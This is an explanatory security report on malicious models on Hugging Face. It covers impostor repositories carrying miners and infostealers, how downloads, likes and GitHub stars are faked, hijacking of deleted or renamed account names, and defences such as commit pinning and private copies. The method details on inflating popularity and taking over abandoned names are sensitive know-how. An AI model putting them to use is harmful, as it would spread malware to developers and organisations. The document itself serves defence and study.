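A later fake used the name of a model that people were still waiting for. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles (2024) describes a Hugging Face repository, dtonala/DeepSeek-R2, that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and describes the real R2 as still in beta at the time. (The notice is dated July 2024, which must be a mistake, because it mentions the popularity of DeepSeek-R1.) A user could have noticed that the fake was in PyTorch format, while DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors.

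### How the cases compare

| Case | Borrowed name and its age | What the victim had to do | Time online | Documented victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packages on PyPI, January 2025 | DeepSeek, 9 days after R1 | Install a package and run its command | Less than a day | None, 222 downloads |
| lqc_model, March 2026 | Qwen2, 21 months | Open a pickle file | 3 days | None, 108 downloads |
| anthfu, April 2026 | Six models and variants of various ages | Run a script | Not reported | None |
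| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | Privacy Filter, under 3 weeks | Run a script on Windows | Probably about a day | None, about 244,000 downloads, mostly fake |
| Mining campaign, from September 2026 | Qwen2, 27 months | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on | Weeks, in two waves | Nine machines, over 32,000 downloads |
| Agent's models, November 2026 | Llama 3.2, 26 months, and Mistral 7B, over 3 years | Load the model with `trust_remote_code` on, or with outdated software | Less than a day | None except the agent itself |

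The last column is nearly empty partly because the hubs and security companies doing the counting can see repositories and downloads, but usually not what happens on the computers that download them. Pluto Security could see the nine machines it counted because miners have to report their work to a network. Someone whose browser passwords are stolen may never connect the theft to a model they tried a week earlier. "None" is therefore not evidence that nobody was harmed, particularly for the fake Privacy Filter, which spent time at the top of the trending list.

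How long a fake stays online is also a poor measure of the damage it does, because more people could see it in one day at the top of that list than in months of obscurity.

None of these attacks required the victim to misspell a model's name. In the two cases with scripts, victims had to follow instructions on a convincing page, and in the others they had to load or run something from an account they didn't know. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have stopped the mining campaign as Pluto Security describes it. Combined with up-to-date software, it would also have stopped the agent's fake Llama, but it would not have helped against Open-OSS.

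### Are the weeks after a release the most dangerous?

Attackers are likely to concentrate on new models because many people search for a new model before they know which account is the real one. Few tutorials link to the right page yet, and a repository that gains thousands of downloads in a day looks normal because genuine releases do that too.

The fake Privacy Filter and the DeepSeek packages fit this idea, since both appeared within three weeks of the release they exploited. The Qwen2 mining campaign counts against it, because Qwen2 was more than two years old and Alibaba had replaced it with several newer generations. The March repository and the agent's two fakes also used old names.

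Three cases used old names and two used new ones, leaving out anthfu's mix of old and new names and the unreleased DeepSeek-R2. But a model is new only for a short time, so weekly rates are a fairer comparison. Two of the five cases came in the first three weeks after the model's release, and three came in the other 127 weeks of its first two and a half years. That is 0.67 cases per week in the early period and about 0.024 in the later one, which is nearly 30 times lower.

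Five cases are too few to support a figure like that, and they aren't a random sample, because they are the ones security companies found and chose to write about. Launches attract researchers as well as attackers, and a fake at the top of the trending list is hard to miss, whereas the attacker's carelessness exposed the first wave of Qwen2 miners. The reported cases therefore probably undercount fakes of older models. The calculation does show that a single week just after a release can be riskier than a single later week, even if most attacks come later.

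If "most dangerous" refers to the harm done, the evidence suggests that old names are more dangerous than new ones, because the only campaign with observed victims and known earnings used an old name.

Attackers may choose a new or old model name depending on whom they want to reach. A new release draws curious people who try it on their own computers, and Open-OSS targeted the browser passwords and wallets on such computers. People setting up a server often need a small, familiar model to test the installation, and a two-year-old Qwen2 works as well for that as a newer model. The miners and the agent's malware were both built for servers. The DeepSeek packages fit this pattern less well, because they appeared right after a release but stole environment variables, which are more useful on a developer's machine or a server than on a casual user's laptop.

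Extra care after a major release would therefore help desktop users most. An operator who checked unfamiliar repositories only in the weeks after a release would have had no reason to check qwen2-tiny.

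## What do downloads, likes and stars say about a repository?

When visitors don't know a publisher, they have little to judge a repository by except figures such as the fake Privacy Filter's 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) notes that people often choose models by download counts, likes or how recent the models are. But a program can generate downloads and likes as easily as a person can, and usually faster.

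### How Hugging Face counts a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain "query files", usually the small configuration file `config.json`. A model may consist of dozens of files, so counting every file would make big models look more popular than small ones. Each request for `config.json` adds one download, even a HEAD request, which asks for a file's details without transferring its contents. A program can therefore add a download to a model of several hundred gigabytes without receiving any of the weights.

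Ordinary use also produces such requests. When a script loads a cached model, the library by default sends a HEAD request to check whether the file has changed. A server that restarts every hour can add 24 downloads a day to the count without fetching anything new.

These figures include repeat requests by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* page. An organization on the Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for a log of individual requests and count the unique downloaders, but only for its own repositories. For datasets, however, the hub counts everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

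Much of the traffic is automated. Many software teams test each change to their code on a fresh machine, which downloads the model again every time. Mirrors, sites that keep copies of the hub's files, also send requests when they check for updates. They can lower the count too, because people who download from a mirror never contact Hugging Face. The Python library for accessing the hub was downloaded 256 million times in 30 days, including by automated builds, according to pepy.tech's *huggingface-hub* in May 2026.

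Coding agents add more requests. Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of the agent traffic that comes through this library. In May 2026, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15.4% of requests and 7.0% of users, while Google's Antigravity accounted for 1.7% of requests and 6.8% of users. The average user of Cursor's agent therefore generated about nine times as many requests as the average Antigravity user.

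Errors can also lower the figures. In June 2026, a developer reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the all-time total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue. Other repositories show zero downloads because the hub's counting rules don't cover their files.

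The counts are still useful. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses them as its main data on the adoption of open models. Hugging Face tells researchers that they are useful but imperfect, and less reliable for fine-grained rankings. They are least reliable for a repository that is a day old, while a few thousand stray requests hardly matter for a model with millions.

### What a like costs and what gets a model onto the trending list

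Anyone with a free account can like a model in one click, without having downloaded it. Even a sincere like may not reflect how well the model performs, since people may like it for its documentation or novelty instead (*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, 2025).

Hugging Face does not seem to have published the formula for its trending list. When a user asked about it in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was another user's guess that the formula wasn't public. The best available evidence is a dataset by Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face, which records the top 20 trending models, datasets and demo apps every day. According to its documentation, the list reflects likes from the previous week, and some users might be tempted to generate fake ones.

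Counting only recent likes lets new models compete with older ones. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August. A new model can't catch up with years of accumulated downloads, but it can get more likes than older models in a single week. An impostor can do the same, as the fake Privacy Filter did with only 667 likes.

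### Who liked the fake Privacy Filter?

HiddenLayer sorted the 667 accounts by the form of their usernames:

| Form of the username | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First name, hyphen, last name, three digits | 504 | 75.6% |
| Adjective, noun, four digits | 153 | 22.9% |
| Anything else | 10 | 1.5% |

So 657 accounts, or 98.5%, fit one of two patterns. Most likely, someone generated the accounts with a program that had two templates, or bought them in two batches. A single username in either pattern would be unremarkable, since many people add digits when the name they want is taken. But hundreds of strangers are unlikely to have all added exactly three digits while nearly everyone else chose an adjective, a noun and exactly four digits.

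HiddenLayer's case would be stronger if it reported how common these patterns are among people who like genuine models. A few of the 657 may be real users, and a few of the other ten may be fake. Still, a group of real users would be very unlikely to produce this table.

The ten leftover accounts also suggest that the repository gained hardly any real likes from reaching the top of the trending list. The attackers didn't need real likes, because a victim could run the script without liking the repository.

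### Why 244,000 downloads are not 244,000 victims

The repository collected its downloads in under 18 hours, or nearly four per second. One computer can easily send four small requests per second, and the hub counts requests, not people, so the attackers could have produced most of the total themselves. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* suggests that they automated some of the downloads to push the repository up the ranking. If the ranking depends only on likes, the downloads wouldn't have moved the repository up, but they would still have made the page more convincing.

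Some of the remaining requests probably came from mirrors, security scanners and programs that collect trending repositories. A download by a person did no harm unless they ran the script on Windows, so the number of victims could be in the thousands or close to zero.

### Six million suspected fake stars on GitHub

The best evidence on faked popularity comes from GitHub, where users click a star to bookmark a project or show that they like it. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. (The first version of the paper had "4.5 Million" in its title. The figures here come from the latest version, which covers more months.)

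Their program, StarScout, looks for two kinds of suspicious behaviour:

1. An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. StarScout ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars, because sellers often require a minimum order of 50.

2. A group of accounts keeps starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least half of the group within 30 days. The method comes from Facebook, which used it to find fake likes.

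The search found six million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Some of the repositories' owners had done nothing wrong, since fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. StarScout therefore kept only repositories that received more than 50 suspected fake stars in at least one month, if those made up over half of that month's stars and if suspected fakes made up over a tenth of all the stars the repository had ever received. This left 3.81 million suspected fake stars, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories. They were a little over 1% of all stars in the archive.

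He and colleagues had no list of known fakes to check these results against, and they didn't want to fund sellers by buying stars. Instead, they tested StarScout on a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed, and it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. They also found that about 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of ordinary repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is strong evidence that StarScout mostly finds bad repositories, but weaker evidence about any particular star or account.

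The use of fake stars grew quickly in 2024. That July, one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign.

### What the fake stars promoted

Most of the suspicious repositories had been deleted before anyone could examine them, so He and colleagues had to judge them by their names. These often advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or cheats for computer games. Similar repositories that were still online contained malware, so the deleted ones probably did too.

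The researchers read the documentation of the surviving repositories. The table compares those that had reached GitHub's trending page with a random sample of those that had neither trended nor been linked to a published software package.

| Content | Reached the trending page (78) | Random sample of the rest (299) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam or phishing | 20.5% | 31.1% |
| AI and language models | 32.1% | 15.1% |
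| Blockchain | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| Tools and applications | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| Tutorials and demos | 5.1% | 20.4% |
| Other | 10.3% | 10.4% |

AI was the largest category among the repositories that trended. Many of the study's AI projects accompanied academic papers or came from startups, so fake stars don't always indicate malware. Startups sometimes buy stars because investors look at star counts.

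One repository with 197 suspected fake stars began as what looked like a machine learning project. Its owner added a link to malware six months later, so an earlier check would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers looked, 175 of the suspected fake stars were still there.

### The price of a star, and what it buys

In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers through Google who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star, some promising delivery within hours. At those prices, 667 stars would cost between $67 and about $1,080. The likes on the fake Privacy Filter may have cost more or less, but the comparison suggests that a top position could be cheap.

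Attackers with enough accounts don't have to buy stars. In late 2026, the accounts behind 1,559 GitHub repositories promoting fake game cheats gave one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). Those stars would have cost $34,000 at ten cents each.

He et al. compared repositories' monthly figures to see whether fake stars attract real ones. When a repository gained 1% more fake stars in one month, it tended to gain 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. A 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and a careless project might both buy stars and lose its audience for other reasons.

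The results should discourage a startup from buying stars but won't discourage someone spreading malware. About 84% of the repositories with fake campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a penalty that starts after two months comes too late to affect them.

Fake stars rarely got a repository onto GitHub's trending page. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake stars appeared in an archive of that page, although the archive covers just five programming languages. GitHub's ranking seems to filter out most fakes. Hugging Face's ranking failed badly in May 2026, but one case doesn't show how often it fails or whether GitHub's is more reliable.

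### No comparable study of model hubs

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of fake likes or downloads on a model hub. *Learning From the Best* (2026) is the closest. It examines which documentation and technical features distinguish popular from unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face, but not whether the popularity is real.

A study of likes looks feasible, since HiddenLayer examined the accounts behind one repository's likes. Downloads would be much harder to study because outsiders see only totals. The detailed logs are available only to Hugging Face and to publishers who pay for them, and the publisher of a malicious repository is the attacker.

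### How fake popularity spreads

A fake repository that gets onto a popular list reaches people who never searched for it. RH-ISAC's *Researchers Discover Mass Manipulation of GitHub Search Functionalities to Distribute Malware* reports that attackers have used fake stars and automated updates to move malicious GitHub repositories up the search results. The updates help because users can sort results by the latest change.

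Other programs then copy the ranking. On 30 November 2026, InsiderLLM's automated news monitor picked out nine "trending" GitHub repositories that claimed to offer Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and other AI tools. The site's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reports that all nine were fakes. A person checked them before the site recommended any to readers, but a site that published its monitor's results automatically would have advertised malware.

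AI agents can make the same mistake with nobody checking. Glama's *huggingface_trending* page describes a tool that lets agents browse the hub and sorts models by trending by default. An agent that used such a tool to look for new models on 7 May could have received the fake Privacy Filter as its first result. Agents that choose by downloads are no safer, and each one that downloads the fake raises the count that later agents see.

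Security tools can also be fooled if they assume that a popular name must be the genuine one.

### Would better counting help?

The simplest improvement would be for Hugging Face to count model downloads the way it already counts dataset downloads, with at most one per IP address every five minutes. A single address could then add at most 216 downloads in 18 hours, so faking 244,000 in that time would take about 1,130 addresses. Attackers can rent that many, but doing so is more work than running one script. The change would also undercount downloads for publishers whose users share an address, such as a university class.

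Hugging Face could also give less weight to likes from new accounts. This would hurt honest newcomers most, because their first likes often come from colleagues and students who joined the hub to support them. StarScout has the same weakness, since someone who opens an account, stars a friend's project and never returns looks just like a bot.

It also would not stop a patient attacker. The fake game cheats on GitHub came from newly registered accounts, but their 3,501 pages on Hugging Face belonged to 175 older accounts, most created in 2025. Some of these accounts appear to have been hijacked, which gives the attacker a real person's history.

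Hao He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from users who are active or who use the project, and quietly ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. Ignoring the stars is safer than punishing the repository. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, it would still wrongly accuse about 180 of them. If fake stars led to removal, anyone could also get a competitor's repository removed by buying a few hundred fake stars for it.

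They also found malicious repositories that had lost all their fake stars but were still online. GitHub had apparently removed the fake accounts without checking the repositories they promoted. A sudden burst of fake engagement is a good reason to inspect the files, whether or not the hub corrects the count.

Hugging Face could have a person check each model before it enters the top 20 of the trending list. Only a few new models reach that list each day, so the work would be manageable. An honest publisher might lose several hours of attention during launch week, which is a real loss for a small team. To catch the fake Privacy Filter, a reviewer would only have had to notice that a model card copied from OpenAI included instructions to run a script from somebody else's account.

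## What happens to a model's name when its account is deleted or renamed?

An attacker who takes over an abandoned name gets the model's existing users, so they don't need fake likes or a place on the trending list to attract new ones. The users' programs keep downloading from the same name and load whatever its new owner has put there.

The attack can go two ways, depending on what the old owner did before leaving. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate both with DentalAI and toothfAIry.

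### When the owner deletes the account

1. DentalAI deletes its organization on the hub, and toothfAIry disappears with it.
2. Programs that ask for DentalAI/toothfAIry get a 404 error.
3. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a repository called toothfAIry.
4. The same programs work again, now with the attacker's files.

Downloads fail until someone registers the name again, which gives users a chance to notice that the model is gone. A team that depends on it will probably find a replacement within days, so an attacker who takes the name mostly reaches unmaintained material, such as old tutorials and scripts that run once a quarter. A machine that still has the model in its cache may not show the error. Few people investigate when the name returns and a broken program starts working again.

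According to Hugging Face, the hub returns a 404 error to outsiders when an owner makes a repository private, so the error alone doesn't mean that the name is free. Looking up the owner's page is a better check, because an attacker can register the name only if the account is gone.

### When the owner moves the model first

Suppose instead that a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI and transfers toothfAIry to its own organization. The hub now redirects requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry with status code 307, so every program that uses the old name keeps working. The administrators then delete the old organization, which seems like routine cleanup. The programs still work because the redirect remains in place.

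If an attacker registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the hub sends that model instead of redirecting. Users never see an error, and they have had no reason to change the name in their code.

The HTTP status code 307 means a temporary redirect. A program that receives it goes to the new address but requests the old one again next time. Because the hub determines the destination each time the model is loaded, the attacker's version can take effect at the next load.

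| | Account deleted with its models | Models transferred, then account deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the takeover | Error 404 | Redirect 307, everything works |
| After the takeover | The attacker's files load | The attacker's files load |
| What users notice | An outage that ends | Nothing |
| Warning sign before the takeover | The owner's page is missing | The name leads to a different owner, and the old owner's page is missing |

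The warning signs in the last row disappear once the attacker has taken over the name. The name then leads to an ordinary repository under an ordinary account, so checking status codes doesn't reveal the takeover.

The hub sensibly lets a new repository override a redirect, because an owner who reuses a name wants visitors to see the new repository. In the forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos described renaming a repository, deleting it and then creating a new one under the original name, only to find that the old redirect kept getting in the way. Hugging Face's staff blamed the browser's cache and said they had released a change to fix the problem permanently. However, the same behaviour also helps a stranger who has acquired the name.

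Redirects also used to be less complete, according to a user's history in *How to change your username*, a forum thread from mid-2026. In 2021, Hugging Face's staff told an organization that wanted a new name to update its links, because there was no redirect for that kind of move. In a 2022 case, models had moved from the name KB to KBLab. The old name worked in a browser and in git, but the usual loading function in Transformers failed. Developers merged a fix for a related fault in the download library that August. Better redirects kept many programs from breaking, but they also removed a sign that a name had changed.

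### AI Jacking, 2023

The security company Legit Security described the redirect attack in October 2023 (Security Boulevard, *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform*, 2023). It named the attack AI Jacking after repojacking, the same attack on code hosts.

In Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, researchers renamed their own account from high-rep-account to new-high-rep-account, and the hub redirected requests for the old name. They then created another account and found that they could claim the old name.

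Hugging Face has no public archive of past names, so the researchers looked for real targets using the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They collected names from copies of the hub's model list saved on several dates since 2020, then requested each one. When a request led to a redirect, they checked whether the old account name had changed. They found tens of vulnerable accounts. The true number was probably higher, since the Wayback Machine had not saved every page. The researchers say the technique also works for datasets.

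The researchers' best example was sberbank-ai, the former name of an organization now called ai-forever. The researchers registered the old name themselves. The organization's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

The download count doesn't show how many apps an attacker could have corrupted, because it includes repeat requests and only programs that still used the old name would have received the attacker's files. The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* therefore overstated the risk when it treated the count as hundreds of thousands of apps that an attacker could quickly corrupt. Nobody has reported how many programs still used the old name.

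The reports also differ on when a redirect stops working. Legit says it stops once someone registers the old name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* says the new owner must also upload a model with the same name. If Legit is right, users might see errors between the registration and the upload, but an attacker with the files ready could keep that gap to a few seconds.

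### Thousands of projects on GitHub, 2025

Saraf and Balassiano's report of September 2025 added the deletion route and a different kind of search. They began with code that people were still publishing:

1. They searched GitHub for projects that call the functions used to fetch models from Hugging Face.
2. They extracted the model names from those projects.
3. For each name, they checked whether the owner's account was gone and open to registration.

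Researchers found thousands of vulnerable projects, including several well-known ones with many stars. Some referred to deleted models, while others referred to transferred models and still worked normally, so their maintainers had no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers also found reusable names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. A default setting is particularly easy to overlook because the program uses it only when the user doesn't choose a model.

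"Thousands" is the number of projects, and the report doesn't give the number of different names they cite. A few dozen abandoned accounts could explain the total if their models were once popular. Some of the projects may also be abandoned. But the search covered only open-source code. Most companies keep their programs private, so outsiders can't tell which names they contain.

Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogs of Google and Microsoft before they searched GitHub. The researchers carried out all the takeovers in their report and Legit's themselves, and neither report describes a criminal using the technique on Hugging Face.

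That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack on transferred models would produce no errors or user complaints, so we would expect to hear about few of them. The search also takes little effort, since an attacker can take names from public code, as the researchers did, and test them one by one.

### What happened to Runway's Stable Diffusion

In the best-known disappearance of a model, the owner left without putting the model's users at risk. Runway, an AI company in New York, published the popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5. The repository had about 10,700 likes in May 2024, according to a stored copy of its discussion page *Update README.md* (2023).

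Runway removed a Stable Diffusion model on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and one of the researchers, David Thiel, wanted the affected models withdrawn. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained.

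After runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 was removed, programs that used the name began to fail. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, posted on the page of a model that depended on it, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use something else. About a year after the removal, people were still trying to download it. One of them, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the error for a problem with the license agreement and asked Hugging Face to reset it.

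A name that people still request after a year would be useful to an attacker, but Runway deleted only its models and kept its account. In November 2025, its organization page still had Hugging Face's "verified" mark and a note that the company no longer maintained it. Keeping the account takes no extra work, and as long as Runway holds it, nobody else can publish under runwayml, and an old program gets an error instead of a stranger's files.

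The users still had to find the model somewhere else. A reply to aki0327 recommended stable-diffusion-v1-5/stable-diffusion-v1-5, a copy in an account named after the model. In November 2025, the account's page on the hub listed one team member and showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. There is no sign that anything is wrong with it, but Runway didn't choose the account, and a criminal could have registered the name first.

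The user flishh uploaded another copy and clearly warns in its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* that it is a mirror with no connection to Runway.

The name sd-legacy/stable-diffusion-v1-5 redirects to the popular replacement, according to a reply to A2va in *Username case sensitivity causing model push failure on the hub*. Anyone who copied the sd-legacy name into a program now also depends on somebody keeping the sd-legacy account.

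### Hugging Face's rule is not public

Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published a rule on who may register the name of a deleted or renamed account. Its documentation covers moving a single repository. Other information comes from forum posts, two statements Hugging Face made to Legit, and the researchers' tests.

| What the owner does | Published rule for the old name | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
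| Renames or transfers one repository | It redirects to the new name | A new repository under the old name replaces the redirect |
| Renames a personal account | None found | The owner can do this once |
| Renames an organization | None found | Legit registered an organization's old name in 2023 |
| Deletes an account | None found | Saraf and Balassiano registered deleted names in 2025 |

The redirect in the first row is based on a user's summary of the documentation in *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, another thread from mid-2026. The user found no similar promise for a whole organization.

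Hugging Face's staff used to rename personal accounts by email, as they told cburner in the thread *How do I change my username or email?*. Later the site let users rename their own accounts, but only once. Someone in the thread who tried a second time got an error.

In the hub's early years, staff freely let people reuse names. *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, a long forum thread, shows them deleting accounts on request so that users could "start over". One user, khashei, asked them to delete the account bolbolzaban and then uploaded a Persian language model under the same name. This helped users who had misspelled their own names when the site was small, but it became risky as more programs came to depend on names.

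Legit's report gives the only description of how Hugging Face retires names. Legit suggested that Hugging Face retire names as GitHub does, and Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for popular namespaces. The Information reports the same claim, that the hub automatically retires the old names of the most popular models and datasets.

However, the mechanism had not protected the name sberbank-ai. The 250,000 downloads were a total for several models, so perhaps no single model was popular enough to trigger it, or the mechanism may have failed. The company has not published the threshold, and its spokesperson declined to comment. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit, worried that retiring less popular names by hand would not work at the hub's scale.

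After Legit's report, Hugging Face added sberbank-ai to a blocklist by hand. The company didn't respond further, so Legit couldn't say whether the automatic mechanism had changed.

The 2025 report seems to have changed even less on the hub. Saraf and Balassiano discussed their findings with Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft, and wrote that the risk still existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* mentions new checks at Google but nothing new at Hugging Face. The entries in Hugging Face's *Changelog* from 28 May to 30 June 2026 don't mention retiring names either, though one month of entries is weak evidence. The company may have tightened its rules without announcing it, since a public blocklist would show attackers which names to skip.

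Users can't plan around a rule they don't know. The safe assumption is that a stranger can register any name whose owner has left.

### Why a commit hash should stop the attack

According to Legit, Hugging Face advises users to pin a revision so that the download fails after a takeover. This works with a commit hash but not with a branch or tag, although the same setting accepts all three.

A git commit records one version of a repository, and its hash depends on the files, the author, the date, a message and the previous commit's hash. The large weight files are stored outside git, but the commit includes a small pointer with each file's fingerprint, so the hash covers them too.

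If an attacker recreates DentalAI/toothfAIry, the new repository starts with a new first commit, so its commit hashes differ from the old ones. If a clinic requests the model by its original hash, the load fails because the new repository doesn't contain that commit.

To make the old hash point to different files, an attacker would have to match a hash that somebody else has already produced. Nobody has publicly done this with SHA-1, the hash function Git normally uses. SHA-1 has a known weakness that lets someone prepare two different files with the same hash, but matching an existing hash is much harder.

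The attacker could, however, upload the genuine history from a saved copy and add malicious files in a newer commit. The old hash would then exist again. A pinned program would load the original files, while an unpinned one would load the attacker's. The clinic would therefore get the original files, but it would see no error indicating that the name has a new owner.

Neither Legit nor Saraf and Balassiano report loading a pinned revision from a repository they had taken over. The protection from pinning follows from how git works, and a defender could test it in a few minutes with two spare accounts.

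A branch or tag gives no such protection, because the repository's owner chooses its name. Every new repository on the hub has a `main` branch. If the clinic's code loads a tag called v2.0.1, the attacker can read that name in public code and create a matching tag. Hugging Face's example of loading a specific version uses that tag, so copying it protects against unexpected updates from an honest owner but not against a new owner.

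The hash must also be complete. The download guide from Hugging Face requires the full hash instead of the usual seven-character short form. (The sample in Saraf and Balassiano's report has a 16-character placeholder, which people shouldn't take as the right length.)

A pinned load can also fail without an attack, for instance if the developer deletes the model or rewrites its history. A missing commit gives a different error from a missing repository and deserves more suspicion, because somebody is publishing under the name but the pinned version is gone. The clinic should find out who owns the account before deleting the pin to fix the error, since an unpinned load would fetch the attacker's files if the name has been hijacked.

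### Code from a second repository

Even when toothfAIry is pinned to a commit, it can run code that isn't pinned. Its configuration file can tell Transformers to load the model's Python code from another repository, such as VisionLab/dental-net. Developers do this so that several models can share one copy of the code. The commit hash fixes the other repository's name in the configuration file, but not that repository's contents.

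A model's code can be in a different repository from the model itself, so Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for the version of the code. For example, a clinic might use the model toothfAIry, whose code is in VisionLab/dental-net. If the clinic turns on `trust_remote_code` and pins only the model, the library takes the latest code from VisionLab/dental-net. If VisionLab deleted its account, a stranger could register the name and run code on the clinic's machines, even though the model is pinned. To prevent this, the clinic would have to set `code_revision` to a full commit hash from VisionLab/dental-net.

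Weights can also come from a second repository. An adapter is a small set of changes to an existing model, and its configuration names the base model it needs. Pinning the adapter does not by itself pin the base model. Many adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed the Runway model or a copy of it, so their users were affected when it disappeared, even if they had never referred to it directly.

### What a private copy adds

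A pin prevents a program from loading the wrong files, but the program still can't load the right ones if they are no longer available. The clinic could avoid that problem by keeping its own copy of toothfAIry. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this for sensitive systems, after the team has scanned and checked the files.

The clinic can leave its programs unchanged. According to JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*, a company can direct the Hugging Face library to its own server by changing an environment variable that holds the hub's address. The code still uses the name DentalAI/toothfAIry, but the company now controls which model that name loads.

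This works only if the server holds a fixed copy. Some internal servers fetch a model from the hub whenever someone requests one they don't have, so they still rely on the public name for the first download and each time they refresh their copy.

| Event | Latest version from the hub | Pinned to a full hash | Private copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger takes over the name | Loads the stranger's files | Fails, or loads the original files | Keeps working |
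| The developer deletes the model | Fails | Fails, unless the files are in the cache | Keeps working |
| The developer fixes a fault | Gets the fix at the next load | Misses it until someone changes the hash | Misses it until someone replaces the copy |
| The developer withdraws a harmful model | Stops at the next load | Stops, unless the files are in the cache | Keeps running the withdrawn model |

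Pinning a version also means missing later fixes. A developer may correct a mistake in the configuration or replace a pickle file with a safer format, but a clinic that pinned the old version last year would still have the fault. To get the fixes safely, someone has to follow the developer's releases, review each change and test the new version before switching. That may take an afternoon every few months for one model, but a company with two hundred models needs to make it someone's job.

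A company that keeps private copies of models needs some way to learn that a developer has withdrawn one and why. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, people with their own copies could keep using it. That was convenient for artists in the middle of a project, but Thiel wanted the models gone because of what they could still produce.

A pin needs one extra setting and no storage, which is much less than a private copy needs. It is enough for most programs, as long as a failed load is only an inconvenience. A clinic that needs the model every morning should also keep a private copy.

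In either case, it is worth following Legit's advice to replace any name that redirects with the name it leads to. In the Dentalligence example, a programmer who changed DentalAI/toothfAIry to Dentalligence/toothfAIry before the takeover would have been safe without a pin, at least until Dentalligence closed its own account.

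## How did abandoned names reach the model catalogs of Google and Microsoft?

Companies that run AI models on a cloud provider's machines often choose them from the provider's model catalog, where each entry has a button for deploying the model. Their programmers may never visit Hugging Face or type a model's name, but they can still receive a stranger's files because many catalog entries are little more than the name of a model on Hugging Face.

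Google's catalog, Model Garden, was part of the Vertex AI platform when Saraf and Balassiano tested it. Google has since moved Vertex AI's features into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Microsoft has renamed its platform from Azure AI Foundry to Microsoft Foundry.

### Storing the files or only the name

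A provider can copy a model's files into its own storage, or list the model's name and let each deployment fetch the files from the hub. Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* shows both methods. The settings for Gemma 3, a Google model, point to a Google-owned storage folder. To deploy a model from Hugging Face, the customer sends its name in owner/model form, plus an access token if the owner restricts downloads. The sample request does not include a commit hash.

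Azure also used both methods. When a customer deploys a model from Azure's Hugging Face collection, the weights download directly from Hugging Face to the customer's endpoint (the running service that answers requests). Microsoft tells customers that it doesn't host these weights. A company that blocks internet traffic must allow connections to Hugging Face to use these models, but not to use those in the Meta collection.

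The catalog didn't make it obvious whether a model was a stored copy or a fresh download. Ng (2025), who worked at Microsoft, asked this about one model on Microsoft's public help site, in *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, and nobody has answered. The model's catalog address included "version 3", which suggests a fixed set of files but doesn't confirm that it was one.

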